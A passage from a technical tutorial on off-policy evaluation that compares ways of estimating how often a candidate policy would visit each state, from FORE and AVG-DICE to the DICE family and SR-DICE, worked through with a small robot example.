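where $d_0$ now covers starting pairs, with the candidate choosing the action, and $P^{\pi}$ is the chance of moving from one pair to another under the candidate. The numerator is the inflow into the pair and the denominator is its share of the log. Neither is available for a single point in a continuous space, but the function that minimizes

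$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\!\left[w(x)^2\right] - (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{d_0}\!\left[w(x_0)\right] - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\!\left[w_k(x)\,w(x')\right]$$

is exactly this ratio. To see why, take a small state space and collect the terms for one pair. They are half its log share times $w^2$, minus its inflow times $w$, and this is smallest when $w$ equals inflow divided by log share. All three terms are averages over logged transitions or start states. The method therefore needs neither the logging policy nor whole runs, only single transitions and, if there is a discount, a sample of start states.

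Suppose the first guess for the robot is a ratio of 1 for all four pairs of state and route. The first round changes these to the action ratios, 5 for the short route and 0 for the long one, and leaves the corridor at 20.2%. The second round raises the corridor to 50.5%, and the sequence continues as before. The first round produces only the action ratios whenever the log has the same start states and discount as the question, so an auditor who stops there has corrected only for the actions.

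Without a discount, the update doesn't fix the overall scale of the ratio, so small fitting errors can make it drift. Wen and colleagues add a penalty on the squared difference between the ratio's average and one. They prove that a penalty of any strength gives the correctly scaled solution if the fitting is exact, so the auditor doesn't have to keep increasing the penalty. They also move only a fraction $1/\sqrt{t}$ of the way to the new ratio in round $t$, and show that the expected squared violation of flow balance then falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{t}$. Their proof treats sampling error as fresh noise in every round. This is reasonable for small random batches, but a fixed log has the same errors in every round, so the partial steps don't average them out.

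The method works without discounting, so it can estimate the long-run share of time a policy spends in each state. But unless the function class can represent every intermediate ratio, the fitting in each round introduces an error that the next round carries forward. The convergence proof doesn't show that these errors stay small.

### AVG-DICE

Che, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *AVG-DICE*, avoid repeated rounds by going back to products of action ratios. They use the link that Liu, Bacon and Brunskill proved between run weights and the correction ratio at each step, but combine all steps into one average per state:

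$$\hat w(s) = (1-\gamma)\,\bar T \times \text{average over logged visits to } s \text{ of } \gamma^{t}\prod_{j<t}\frac{\pi(a_j\mid s_j)}{\mu(a_j\mid s_j)},$$

where $t$ is the step at which the visit occurs and $\bar T$ is the average length of a logged run. The denominator of this ratio is the plain, undiscounted share of the log, so the auditor doesn't need to reweight the records by step first. In large state spaces a regression replaces the average. It predicts the discounted product from the state by least squares, with a penalty that keeps the average ratio near one. The penalty appears to be essential: without it, the model failed to learn on every test task but one, a simulated pole-balancing task called CartPole.

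The log must contain whole runs, the position of each record within its run, and the logging policy's action probabilities. Che and colleagues prove that in a finite state space the reweighted log gives an unbiased estimate for any function of the state. The proof also shows that if the method averages separately for each state and then sums over the log, the averages cancel, leaving ordinary importance sampling with the weight up to each step and all of its variance. Any reduction in variance therefore has to come from the regression, which smooths over similar states and shrinks extreme values.

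In the robot example, there would be few nonzero products to smooth. A record from the tenth step has a nonzero product only if the robot took the short route nine times in a row. That happens about once in two million runs of that length, and the product is then about two million. Che and colleagues tested much milder cases. For tasks with discrete actions, their logging policy followed the candidate policy 70% of the time and chose at random otherwise, which keeps every action ratio below 1.43.

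They tuned the method for a discount of 0.95 and recommend retuning it for any other, because changing the discount changes every value the regression has to predict. On several tasks, accuracy fell when the log of 4,000 transitions contained 20 runs of 200 steps instead of 40 runs of 100. They suggest that heavily discounted targets may be too small to learn from, or that 20 runs may be too few.

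The products do have one advantage over the other methods here: like whole-run weights, they don't rely on the recorded state being complete.

### Fitted occupancy-ratio evaluation

*Fitted Occupancy-Ratio Evaluation without Bellman Completeness* (van der Laan and Kallus, 2026) again uses repeated rounds. Its method, FORE, has the same update as the variational power method but measures error differently, which allows a proof of convergence under a weaker condition.

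They call the update the adjoint Bellman operator, written $B$, so that $w_{k+1} = Bw_k$. It passes weight forward in time, whereas the ordinary Bellman operator used in FQE passes values backward.

FORE measures error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)},$$

which is zero when two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. By a standard inequality, no share of time can differ between $p$ and $q$ by more than $\sqrt{D/2}$. The proof that $B$ shrinks this divergence is short. Take two different guesses, $p$ and $q$, at how the candidate divides its time.

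1. Move both one step forward under the candidate, which gives $p'$ and $q'$. Applying the same random transitions to both can only blur the difference between them, so $D(p'\,\|\,q') \le D(p\,\|\,q)$.
2. Mix the same start states into both with weight $1-\gamma$. KL divergence is convex, so the divergence between the mixtures is at most $(1-\gamma)D(d_0\,\|\,d_0) + \gamma D(p'\,\|\,q')$. The first term is zero.

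Each round therefore multiplies the divergence by $\gamma$ or less. If $q$ is the candidate's true occupancy, the round leaves it unchanged, so the other guess gets closer to it. For the robot, the divergence from the true occupancy is 0.359 at the start, 0.026 after one round and 0.002 after two, which is much faster than the guaranteed 10% fall per round. After one round, the inequality above limits the error in the corridor's share to 11.4 percentage points, and the actual error is 11.2.

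#### The fit in each round

FORE models the logarithm of the ratio. For any function $h$ in the chosen class, the candidate ratio is

$$w_h(x) = \frac{e^{h(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{D}\!\left[e^{h(x)}\right]}.$$

This is always positive and averages to one over the log, so it needs no penalty to fix its scale. Each round looks for the $w_h$ with the smallest KL divergence from the updated ratio $Bw_k$, measured as $D(Bw_k\,\|\,w_h)$ with both ratios multiplied by the log's distribution. Leaving out the part that doesn't depend on $h$, this means minimizing

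$$\log \mathbb{E}_{D}\!\left[e^{h(x)}\right] - (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{d_0}\!\left[h(x_0)\right] - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\!\left[w_k(x)\,h(x')\right].$$

The last two terms are the same as in the variational power method, except that the log-ratio $h$ replaces the ratio, and only the first term has a different form. The full algorithm is as follows.

1. For each logged transition, draw an action from the candidate in the recorded next state. With only a few actions, average over them instead.
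2. Give every record a weight of one.
3. Fit $h$ by minimizing the loss above, with averages over the log and the start states in place of the expectations. Divide the last average by the average weight.
4. Set each record's new weight to $e^{h(x)}$ divided by the average of $e^{h(x)}$ over the log.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for $K$ rounds.

The loss is convex in $h$, so if $h$ is a weighted sum of fixed features, any local minimum is also a global minimum. Boosted trees and neural networks also work with this loss. As with the variational power method, the log only has to contain single transitions and a sample of start states.

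#### Why realizability is enough

Realizability here means that the true ratio is one of the $w_h$. Completeness, as in FQE, would also require every updated ratio to stay in the class, which is much harder to ensure. Suppose every function in the class assigns a single ratio to the whole corridor, and that this is correct for the candidate's final occupancy. A robot coming from the floor enters at the near end, so in the early rounds the near end gains weight first. The updated ratio then differs between the two ends, so no function in the class matches it.

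FORE has to replace such a ratio with the nearest one in the class. What matters is whether this replacement can undo the progress of the round. Let $u$ be the updated ratio, $v$ its replacement and $w^*$ the true ratio. If the class of functions $h$ is convex and contains the true log-ratio, KL divergence obeys a version of Pythagoras's theorem:

$$D(u\,\|\,w^*) \ge D(u\,\|\,v) + D(v\,\|\,w^*).$$

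So $v$ is at least as close to the truth as $u$ was. The update reduces the divergence by a factor of $\gamma$, and the fit can't increase it, however badly the class represents the intermediate ratio.

FQE lacks this protection because its update shrinks errors averaged over the states the candidate visits, while its regression minimizes errors averaged over the log. A fit that is good on the log can therefore be bad in the states the candidate visits, and the next round builds on that fit. In one seven-state example from van der Laan and Kallus, each round of FQE multiplied the error by 2.1, even though the function class contained the true value function. *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting* (2025) addresses this by weighting the regressions with the correction ratio, which FORE can supply. The choice of error measure also matters when estimating ratios,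 since van der Laan and Kallus have to assume completeness for a variant of FORE that uses squared-error regression.

#### The error bound

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the divergence between FORE's ratio after $K$ rounds and the true ratio is at most

$$C\left[\left(\frac{1+\gamma}{2}\right)^{K}\! D_0 + \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\log^2(en)}{(1-\gamma)^2}\left(r_n^2 + \frac{\log(1/\delta)}{n}\right)\right],$$

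where $D_0$ is the divergence at the start and $n$ the number of logged transitions. The bound uses a slightly generalized divergence, because the fitted weights average to one over the sample and not exactly over the distribution behind it.

The term with $D_0$ is the error from stopping early. For a log of 10,000 transitions, about 180 rounds make it negligible at $\gamma=0.9$, and about 1,840 at $\gamma=0.99$. The robot needs far fewer, but an auditor usually can't know in advance how quickly the effect of a process's past fades.

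The quantity $\varepsilon$ is the divergence between the true ratio and the closest ratio in the class, so it is zero under realizability. It replaces the completeness error in the usual analyses of FQE. The estimate is therefore nearly correct if the class nearly contains the true ratio, even if the class represents the intermediate ratios poorly.

The remaining term is sampling error, and $r_n$ measures how flexible the class is. When $h$ is linear in $d$ features, $r_n^2$ is of order $d\log n/n$. For smooth functions of many variables, $r_n^2$ falls much more slowly with $n$.

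The error in a share of time is bounded by the square root of the whole bound. After this step, raising $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the contribution of $\varepsilon$ by about 3 and that of sampling error by 10. The result holds simultaneously for every question whose answers lie between −1 and 1, including any the auditor adds after the fit.

However, the bound doesn't give an error bar, because $C$ is unknown. $C$ includes a power of $e^{2R}$, where $R$ is the furthest $h$ can be from its average, so it can become enormous when the class allows very uneven ratios. The theorem also assumes independently drawn transitions, but consecutive records from one run depend on each other. Finally, it requires a convex class and an exact minimum in every round, which excludes neural networks as people actually train them.

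#### Where FORE breaks down

The true ratio must be positive on every pair in the log. The robot example violates this condition because its candidate never takes the long route. Here, dropping the long-route records before fitting fixes the problem. Of the remaining records, 20.2% are in the corridor, and FORE goes through the same sequence of shares as at the start of this section, ending at the state ratios found earlier. Multiplying those ratios by 5 gives the short-route ratios for the full log.

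States that the candidate never reaches are harder to handle, because the auditor may not know which states these are. The fitted ratio in them can be tiny but never zero, which makes $\varepsilon$ infinite. A tiny weight on a few irrelevant records probably does little harm in practice, but the guarantee no longer covers this case. Van der Laan and Kallus also assume that ratios close to zero are rare in the log.

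The log must also cover the start states and whatever the candidate would do one step after any logged record, including records of situations that only the old policy reaches. If it doesn't, the full ratio can't be recovered, and a modified version of FORE estimates only the time spent before the candidate leaves the log's coverage. Even when the log formally covers all of these cases, overlap may be weak. Van der Laan and Kallus warn that the ratio may be harder to estimate than the value function when there are many continuous variables or the candidate almost always takes one action.

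### Choosing among them

| Method | Logging probabilities | Whole runs | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting state-action pairs (Yin and Wang) | Not needed | Only if transitions change by step | Few states and few actions |
| Counting states with action ratios (Xie and colleagues) | Needed | Only if transitions change by step | Few states, many or continuous actions |
| Variational power method | Not needed | Not needed | Long-run shares in large state spaces |
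| AVG-DICE | Needed | Needed | Short runs and a candidate close to the logging policy |
| FORE | Not needed | Not needed | Discounted shares in large state spaces |

An auditor who can estimate transition probabilities by counting should do so, because the calculation is transparent and anyone can check an estimate against the records behind it. For the robot, or any other system that a few hundred well-chosen states describe adequately, a fitted ratio adds little and introduces new sources of error.

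In larger spaces, FORE seems the better default for discounted questions because it is the only one of the three regression methods with a guarantee that holds even when the function class cannot represent the intermediate steps. The guarantee weakens as $\gamma$ approaches one, so the variational power method is a reasonable alternative for long-run shares. AVG-DICE is worth trying when the runs are short enough to keep the products small and the auditor doubts that the recorded state is complete. FQE may be easier to fit than any of these ratios if there is only one question to answer and the candidate differs so much from the logging policy that a few records would receive most of the weight.

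## Estimating visitation by balancing flows against a critic

FORE and the variational power method apply flow balance repeatedly until the ratio stops changing. An auditor can instead propose a ratio, measure how badly it violates the balance, and adjust it until no violation remains. In a continuous state space, states rarely repeat, so the auditor has to average the violations over many states, using weights given by a function called a critic. If the average is zero for every critic in a rich enough class, the ratio is correct.

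### Liu's estimator and its kernel version

Liu and colleagues built their 2018 estimator this way. Take the flow-balance equation for the state ratio, multiply both sides by a critic $f(s')$ and sum over all states. The difference between the two sides is

$$L(w,f) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{d_0}[f(s_0)] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\!\left[w(s)\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\mu(a\mid s)}f(s')\right] - \mathbb{E}_{D}[w(s)f(s)].$$

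The first two terms add up the time that starts in or flows into each state, and the last is the time that the proposed ratio assigns to that state. All three are averages over start states or logged transitions. *Minimax Weight and Q-Function Learning for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Uehara, Huang and Jiang, 2019) simplified the original loss to this form, which works even if the share of the log in each state is not a discounted occupancy. The true ratio makes $L$ zero for every $f$, and it is the only ratio that does so when there is a discount and the log covers every state.

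Suppose the auditor first guesses a ratio of 1 in both of the robot's states, meaning that the candidate would spend the same share of its time in each state as in the log. The inflow into the corridor is then 50.5%, but the guess assigns it only 20.2%. A critic that is 1 in the corridor and 0 on the floor gives $L = 0.303$. A critic that is 1 everywhere gives zero, because the surplus in the corridor cancels the deficit on the floor. For this guess, $L$ is 0.303 times the critic's value in the corridor minus its value on the floor, so the test can detect the error only if an available critic has different values in the two states.

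Liu and colleagues choose the ratio whose worst violation is smallest:

$$\min_w \max_{f\in\mathcal F} L(w,f)^2.$$

The class $\mathcal F$ of critics has to be bounded, since doubling a critic doubles the violation. Dividing $w$ by its average over the log before computing the loss keeps $w$ from shrinking to zero.

One choice of class removes the inner maximization. A kernel $k(s,\bar s)$ measures how similar two states are, and it defines a space of functions that are smooth in a corresponding sense. If $\mathcal F$ contains all functions in that space up to a fixed size, the worst violation has a formula, which without a discount is

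$$\max_{f\in\mathcal F} L(w,f)^2 = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\Delta\,\bar\Delta\,k(s',\bar s')\bigr], \qquad \Delta = w(s)\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\mu(a\mid s)} - w(s').$$

The bar marks a second transition, drawn independently of the first. The formula multiplies the violations of the two transitions and weights the product by how similar their next states are. Its value is large when transitions into similar states have violations of the same sign. With a kernel that is 1 for identical states and 0 otherwise, the discounted version is the sum of the squared violations, which is 0.183 for the robot's first guess.

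The formula handles only the critic, so the auditor still has to fit the ratio. Liu and colleagues used a neural network for this when states were continuous. The auditor also has to choose the distance scale over which similarity falls. Liu and colleagues set it to the median distance between observed states, but a scale that suits a whole building might be too coarse to separate the two ends of the corridor.

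The more serious limitation is that computing the factor $\pi/\mu$ requires the logging policy's action probabilities. Nachum and colleagues also warn that very uneven action ratios can destabilize the fit.

### Deriving DualDICE

DualDICE estimates the state-action ratio without $\mu$. The derivation starts from a parabola. For positive $m$, the expression $\tfrac12 mx^2 - nx$ is smallest at $x = n/m$. Put a pair's share of the log in place of $m$ and the candidate's occupancy of the pair in place of $n$, and add up over all pairs:

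$$J(x) = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\bigl[x(s,a)^2\bigr] - \mathbb{E}_{d^{\pi}}\bigl[x(s,a)\bigr].$$

The function $x$ that minimizes this is the correction ratio. The variational power method minimizes the same kind of quadratic in each round, using the inflow from its current guess in place of the true occupancy. But the auditor has no samples from the true occupancy, so the last term of the objective above needs to change.

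To remove it, treat $x$ as a reward and let $\nu$ be the candidate's value function for that reward:

$$\nu(s,a) = x(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\nu(s',a')\bigr],$$

where the candidate chooses $a'$ in the next state. The value at the start of a run is the total discounted reward, so $(1-\gamma)$ times the average starting value is the average of $x$ under the candidate's occupancy. Rewriting $J$ in terms of $\nu$ gives

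$$J(\nu) = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\Bigl[\bigl(\nu(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\nu(s',a')]\bigr)^2\Bigr] - (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{d_0}\bigl[\nu(s_0,a_0)\bigr].$$

The difference inside the square is the Bellman residual of $\nu$. By construction it equals $x$, so at the minimum the residuals are the correction ratios. For the robot:

| State and route | $\nu$ | Discounted average of the next $\nu$ | Residual |
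|---|---|---|---|
| Floor, short | 103.28 | 100.88 | 2.40 |
| Corridor, short | 120.89 | 105.63 | 15.26 |
| Floor, long | 94.54 | 94.54 | 0 |
| Corridor, long | 97.71 | 97.71 | 0 |

These are the ratios found at the outset. The values of $\nu$ are large because they add up the ratios of all the pairs the candidate will pass through. A tenth of the starting value is 10.33, which is the average ratio under the candidate and also the mean squared ratio over the log. Subtracting one gives the variance of 9.3 reported earlier.

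The auditor can't minimize $J(\nu)$ directly from single records, because the average over next states is inside the square. When the robot takes the short route from the floor, a record that ends on the floor has a residual of 10.33 and one that ends in the corridor has a residual of −5.52. They average to the correct value, 2.40, but the average of their squares is 68.6, far above 5.8, the square of 2.40. The excess comes from variation in $\nu$ between possible next states, so minimizing the squared residuals of single records makes $\nu$ too flat. Even with unlimited data, this method would estimate the robot's corridor share at 25.7%, barely above the 20.2% in the uncorrected log.

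Fenchel duality solves this problem by writing a convex function as the maximum over a family of straight lines. For the square,

$$\tfrac12 y^2 = \max_{\zeta}\bigl(\zeta y - \tfrac12\zeta^2\bigr),$$

and the maximum is at $\zeta = y$. With a separate $\zeta$ for each pair, the objective becomes

$$\min_{\nu}\max_{\zeta}\ \mathbb{E}_{D}\Bigl[\zeta(s,a)\bigl(\nu(s,a)-\gamma\nu(s',a')\bigr)-\tfrac12\zeta(s,a)^2\Bigr] - (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{d_0}\bigl[\nu(s_0,a_0)\bigr].$$

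Because the residual is no longer squared, single transitions give an unbiased estimate of the objective and its gradients. The best $\zeta$ for each pair is the average residual, so the fitted $\zeta$ is itself the correction ratio. The inputs are single transitions, a sample of start states and the candidate's action probabilities.

The same derivation works with convex functions other than the square, and Nachum and colleagues got their smallest errors on a simple grid task with an exponent of 1.5. Their bound on the mean squared error has three parts: sampling error of order $1/\sqrt N$ for $N$ transitions, approximation error from function classes that don't contain the solution, and optimization error. Neural networks reduce the approximation error, but nobody can say in advance how large they make the optimization error.

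### What the critic class must contain

In DualDICE, $\nu$ acts as the critic. If the auditor changes $\nu$ slightly in the direction of some function $f$, the objective changes in proportion to

$$L(w,f) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{d_0}[f(s_0,a_0)] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{D}[w(s,a)f(s',a')] - \mathbb{E}_{D}[w(s,a)f(s,a)],$$

with $\zeta$ in place of $w$. This is Liu's loss for state-action pairs, and the action ratio has disappeared from it. Uehara and colleagues minimize the largest value of this loss directly, a method they call minimax weight learning. A kernel again removes the inner maximization, which DualDICE can't avoid.

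If the ratio and the critics are all weighted sums of the same features $\phi(s,a)$, the whole problem reduces to one set of linear equations. The ratio is $\phi(s,a)^\top\alpha$ with

$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}_{D}\Bigl[\bigl(\phi(s,a)-\gamma\phi(s',a')\bigr)\phi(s,a)^\top\Bigr]^{-1}(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{d_0}[\phi(s_0,a_0)].$$

With one feature for each pair, this gives the same answer as estimating the transition probabilities by counting. Uehara and colleagues prove that its variance then matches the lower bound for the problem in large samples. For the robot's corridor share, the bound corresponds to a typical error of 1.6 percentage points with 10,000 records. Liu's version has a larger variance in this setting, although Uehara and colleagues suggest that known action probabilities may still help when data are scarce.

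Outside such small problems, the result depends on the critic class. Liu and colleagues prove that when the critic is the value function of the quantity of interest, the violation equals the error in the estimate. For the corridor, that value function is the expected discounted number of corridor steps still to come, which is 6.16 from the floor and 7.53 from the corridor. The difference is 1.37, and 1.37 × 0.303 = 0.414, which matches the first guess's error of 41.4 percentage points. The simpler critic, which was 1 in the corridor and 0 elsewhere, gave only 0.303 because it left out the effect of a misplaced step on later ones. In a process where that effect lasts for the whole run, the error in a share can be up to $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the violation, so at $\gamma = 0.99$ a violation of one percentage point can mean an error of up to 100 percentage points.

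The largest violation therefore bounds the error if the critic class contains the value function, or if some weighted average of its members equals the value function. The auditor needs a ratio class that contains the true ratio and a critic class that contains the value function. This is a weaker requirement than the completeness that FQE needs, and FORE needs only the condition on the ratio class.

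However, Uehara and colleagues show that a constant weight can pass the test if the class contains only the value function. If the only critic is the corridor's value function, a weight of 3.05 on every record has zero violation and gives the correct corridor share. The same weights put the floor's share at 244% and the average step at 15.9 seconds, about twice the true 7.7. This may not matter to someone with a single question, and constant weights have very low variance. An auditor who plans to reuse the ratio needs critics for all the questions it will be used to answer.

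To bound the error in every state's share, the class of critics must contain, for each state, the value function of a reward that is 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere. *Minimax Weight Learning for Absorbing MDPs* (2023) uses the corresponding functions for state-action pairs in its analysis of runs that end. Bounding the error in the ratio itself requires larger critics, because Liu and colleagues divide each state's function by that state's share of the log. If a state makes up a thousandth of the log, its critic must be a thousand times larger.

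Adding critics also adds noise, because a flexible critic can fit violations that exist only in the sample. The sampling error in the bound of Uehara and colleagues therefore grows with the size of the critics and the flexibility of both classes. In an extreme example from their paper, the critics may depend on the entire history of a run, and only the product of action ratios passes every test. A sensible critic class would probably contain smooth functions of the state, plus an FQE estimate of the value function for each question on the auditor's list.

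### GenDICE and the missing discount

A critic that is 1 everywhere only tests the scale of the ratio. Its violation is

$$L(w,1) = (1-\gamma)\bigl(1-\mathbb{E}_{D}[w]\bigr).$$

If every weight is twice as large as it should be, the violation of flow balance is 0.1 in size at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 0.01 at $\gamma = 0.99$. Long-run shares have no discount, so the violation is zero, and any multiple of the true ratio, including zero, satisfies flow balance.

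DualDICE also becomes more sensitive to errors in $\nu$ as the discount factor approaches one. If the robot's runs lasted 100 steps on average, $\nu$ would be 1,145 for the short route on the floor and 1,164 in the corridor, but the residuals would be only 1.9 and 15.5. A 1% error in $\nu$ would be enough to ruin the ratio. Without a discount, $\nu$ would be infinite.

Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *GenDICE*, therefore work with the ratio directly. They minimize a divergence between the inflow into each pair and the time the ratio assigns to it, and add the penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}(\mathbb{E}_{D}[w]-1)^2$. As in the variational power method, any positive $\lambda$ gives the correctly scaled solution. When they removed the penalty in a test, training produced a useless trivial ratio. Fenchel duality again turns the problem into a contest between the ratio and a critic:

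$$\min_{w\ge 0}\max_{f,u}\ L(w,f) - \tfrac14\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\bigl[w(s,a)f(s,a)^2\bigr] + \lambda\Bigl(u\bigl(\mathbb{E}_{D}[w]-1\bigr)-\tfrac12u^2\Bigr).$$

The extra number $u$ implements the scale penalty. The ratio must stay non-negative, so the network's output is usually squared.

### GradientDICE's objection

Zhang, Liu and Whiteson (2020), in *GradientDICE*, argue that this squaring undermines the theory behind GenDICE. The objective is convex in the ratio and concave in the critic, which allows simple gradient methods to converge. But training adjusts the parameters behind the ratio, and once the output is squared, the objective may no longer be convex in those parameters. Leaving out the square doesn't help, because $w$ can then be negative. The term $\tfrac14\mathbb{E}_{D}[wf^2]$ limits the critic only where $w$ is positive, so the critic can increase the objective without limit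 where $w$ is negative.

They illustrate the problem with a single state and two actions. The log and the candidate both choose each action half the time, so both ratios should be 1. With squared outputs, all the gradients are zero when both ratios and the critic are zero and $u = -1$. Training that reaches this point exactly will stop there. Moving the ratios slightly would restart training, so the example shows that GenDICE isn't guaranteed to find the correct ratios, but it doesn't show that training often gets stuck.

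GradientDICE replaces the divergence with a squared difference, which changes only the critic's penalty, to $\tfrac12\mathbb{E}_{D}[f^2]$. Because this penalty doesn't contain $w$, the critic stays bounded whatever the sign of the ratio, and the network's output doesn't need to be squared. Training provably converges if the ratio and the critic are both weighted sums of fixed features. Without a discount, the proof also requires a small penalty on the size of the ratio's coefficients, which biases the answer. Shrinking this penalty makes the bias disappear only under further conditions, which hold when each pair has its own feature. The theorem doesn't extend to neural networks. Nothing keeps the ratio non-negative, so some pairs can end up with negative shares of time.

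### One objective for the whole family

Yang, Nachum and colleagues (2020), in *Off-Policy Evaluation via the Regularized Lagrangian*, showed that all of these methods are versions of one optimization problem: choose the shares of time that maximize the average reward, subject to flow balance under the candidate. Only one set of shares satisfies the balance, so there is nothing to maximize, but the problem now has a standard form. Its Lagrangian adds the flow violation of each pair to the objective, multiplied by a price. With $g$ as the reward, this gives

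$$\max_w\min_Q\ (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{d_0}[Q(s_0,a_0)] + \mathbb{E}_{D}\bigl[w(s,a)\bigl(g(s,a)+\gamma Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\bigr)\bigr].$$

At the solution, $w$ is the correction ratio and $Q$ is the candidate policy's value function. The methods differ in what they add to this objective to make it easier to solve.

| Method | Penalty on | Keeps ratios non-negative | Fixes the average ratio at one |
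|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax weight learning | Neither | No | No |
| DualDICE | Ratio | No | No |
| GenDICE | Critic | Yes | Yes |
| GradientDICE | Critic | No | Yes |
| BestDICE | Ratio | Yes | Yes |

The first four methods leave $g$ out of the objective. BestDICE is the combination that Yang and colleagues recommend after their tests, preferably with $g$ included. The table follows their classification, which leaves out the $w$ in GenDICE's critic penalty.

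The auditor can get an estimate from the solution by reweighting the log with $w$, by averaging $Q$ over the start states (adding a correction if the method fixes the average ratio), or by evaluating the whole Lagrangian, which combines the two. Yang and colleagues worked out which of these estimates are correct with unlimited data and unrestricted functions. They considered all eight combinations of three choices, namely whether the penalty is on the ratio or the critic, whether $g$ is included, and whether the ratios must be non-negative. Reweighting with $w$ is correct in six of the eight, and averaging $Q$ in only one.

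Without a penalty on the critic $Q$, the minimization over $Q$ enforces flow balance exactly. Only one ratio satisfies the balance, so a penalty on the ratio $w$ can't change it and distorts $Q$ instead. A penalty on the critic allows some violation of flow balance wherever $Q$ isn't zero, which biases the ratio. But if $g$ is left out of the objective, the solution for $Q$ is zero and the critic penalty has no effect. GenDICE and GradientDICE rely on this, so adding $g$ to either method's objective would bias the ratio, even with perfect optimization.

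The combined estimate is correct whenever $w$ or $Q$ is. In practice neither is exact, and Yang and colleagues found that errors in both affected the combination, so reweighting with $w$ alone was usually more accurate. They also found a slight advantage to including $g$, but that result concerns the accuracy of a single reward estimate. If more questions may be added later, leaving $g$ out seems safer, because a fit with limited function classes could otherwise favor the question used in training.

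### How saddle-point training goes wrong

Without penalties, the Lagrangian is linear in $w$ and linear in $Q$, so it has no curvature to draw training toward the solution. A toy version has one number $x$ for the ratio's error, one number $y$ for the critic's error, and the objective $xy$. If gradient steps of size 0.1 update both at once, each step multiplies the distance from the solution by $\sqrt{1.01}$. The pair spirals outward, and after 1,000 steps it is about 145 times as far away as it started. A penalty on either number adds curvature, and small enough steps then spiral inward. With neural networks, the penalties apply to the functions' values rather than to the parameters being trained, so training may not converge even with penalties.

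The most visible symptom is an estimate that keeps swinging or drifting as training continues, so the reported corridor share depends on when the operator stopped. Fits from different random starting points may also disagree. The average weight over the log should stay close to one, and if it falls toward zero, the ratio is collapsing to the trivial solution. Negative weights on a large part of the log are another warning sign, but this check doesn't apply to GenDICE, which squares its outputs.

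In ordinary regression, a low training loss means a good fit, but here it can also mean that the critic is missing violations that a better one would find. The operator can check this by freezing the ratio and training a new critic on transitions held out from the fit. If the new critic finds a much larger violation, the ratio still doesn't balance the flows.

Another check is to estimate visitation for the logging policy itself, since counting visits in the log then gives the correct answer. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2021) ran this test on a simulated running robot in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Marginalized Importance Sampling with the Successor Representation*. DualDICE and GradientDICE did surprisingly poorly, even though the target and logging policies were identical. On Atari games, where the states are images, DualDICE's errors often grew by many orders of magnitude.

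### SR-DICE: replacing the contest

Fujimoto and colleagues return to DualDICE's quadratic and treat $x$ as an imaginary reward, but they keep $x$ as the unknown instead of switching to $\nu$. Any change to $x$ also changes its value function, which would normally have to be fitted again. Their method, SR-DICE, avoids this with the successor representation, which records how often the candidate will visit each state from a given starting point, with later visits discounted. The successor representation doesn't depend on the reward, so once the auditor has it, the value of any reward is a weighted sum.

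Starting from the floor, the robot's successor representation is 6.16 steps in the corridor and 3.84 on the floor. Multiplying by $1-\gamma$ gives 61.6% and 38.4%, and dividing these by the short-route pairs' shares of the log gives the ratios 15.26 and 2.40. In a small state space, then, the successor representation is enough to answer the auditor's question, and computing the ratios only requires a further division.

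In large state spaces, SR-DICE works with features and has three stages.

1. Train a network to compress each state-action pair into features $\phi(s,a)$ from which a second network can reconstruct the pair.
2. Train another network, $\psi(s,a)$, to predict the discounted sum of future features under the candidate. Its target for each logged transition is $\phi(s,a)+\gamma\psi(s',a')$, where the $\psi$ in the target comes from an older copy of the network.
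3. Write the ratio as $\phi(s,a)^\top\beta$ and choose $\beta$ to minimize

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\bigl[(\phi(s,a)^\top\beta)^2\bigr] - (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{d_0}\bigl[\psi(s_0,a_0)^\top\beta\bigr].$$

The last stage has no critic. The loss is convex, and if no feature is redundant, its unique solution is

$$\beta^* = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{D}[\phi\phi^\top]^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}_{d_0}[\psi(s_0,a_0)].$$

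If $\psi$ is exact and the log covers everything the candidate does, this is the least-squares fit to the true ratio. The fit is not constrained to be non-negative.

The successor representation also provides a more direct estimate. The auditor can regress the quantity of interest $g$ on the features, which gives coefficients $b = \mathbb{E}_{D}[\phi\phi^\top]^{-1}\mathbb{E}_{D}[\phi g]$, and apply them to $\psi$ at the start states. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that this always equals the estimate from reweighting the log. The proof takes one line:

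$$\mathbb{E}_{D}\bigl[(\phi^\top\beta^*)\,g\bigr] = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{d_0}[\psi(s_0,a_0)]^\top\,\mathbb{E}_{D}[\phi\phi^\top]^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}_{D}[\phi g] = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{d_0}[\psi(s_0,a_0)]^\top b.$$

The middle expression equals the expressions on either side of it, whether or not $\psi$ is accurate. Fujimoto and colleagues conclude that there is little reason to prefer SR-DICE for estimating a single value. But it also provides a weight for every record, which an auditor can inspect or reuse.

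The difficulty has moved to the second stage, training $\psi$, which amounts to running FQE with the features as rewards and can fail in the same way when the function class isn't complete. If the features don't capture the robot's distance from the nearest person, neither estimate will be very informative about how often it gets too close. The auditor can add the indicator of each state of concern to the features, but for those concerns SR-DICE then returns exactly the discounted count that $\psi$ predicts. Because this agreement follows from algebra, it doesn't independently confirm either estimate. For an independent check, the auditor needs a method that doesn't use the same $\psi$, such as FORE or one of the critic-based fits.

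## How accurate the estimates have been

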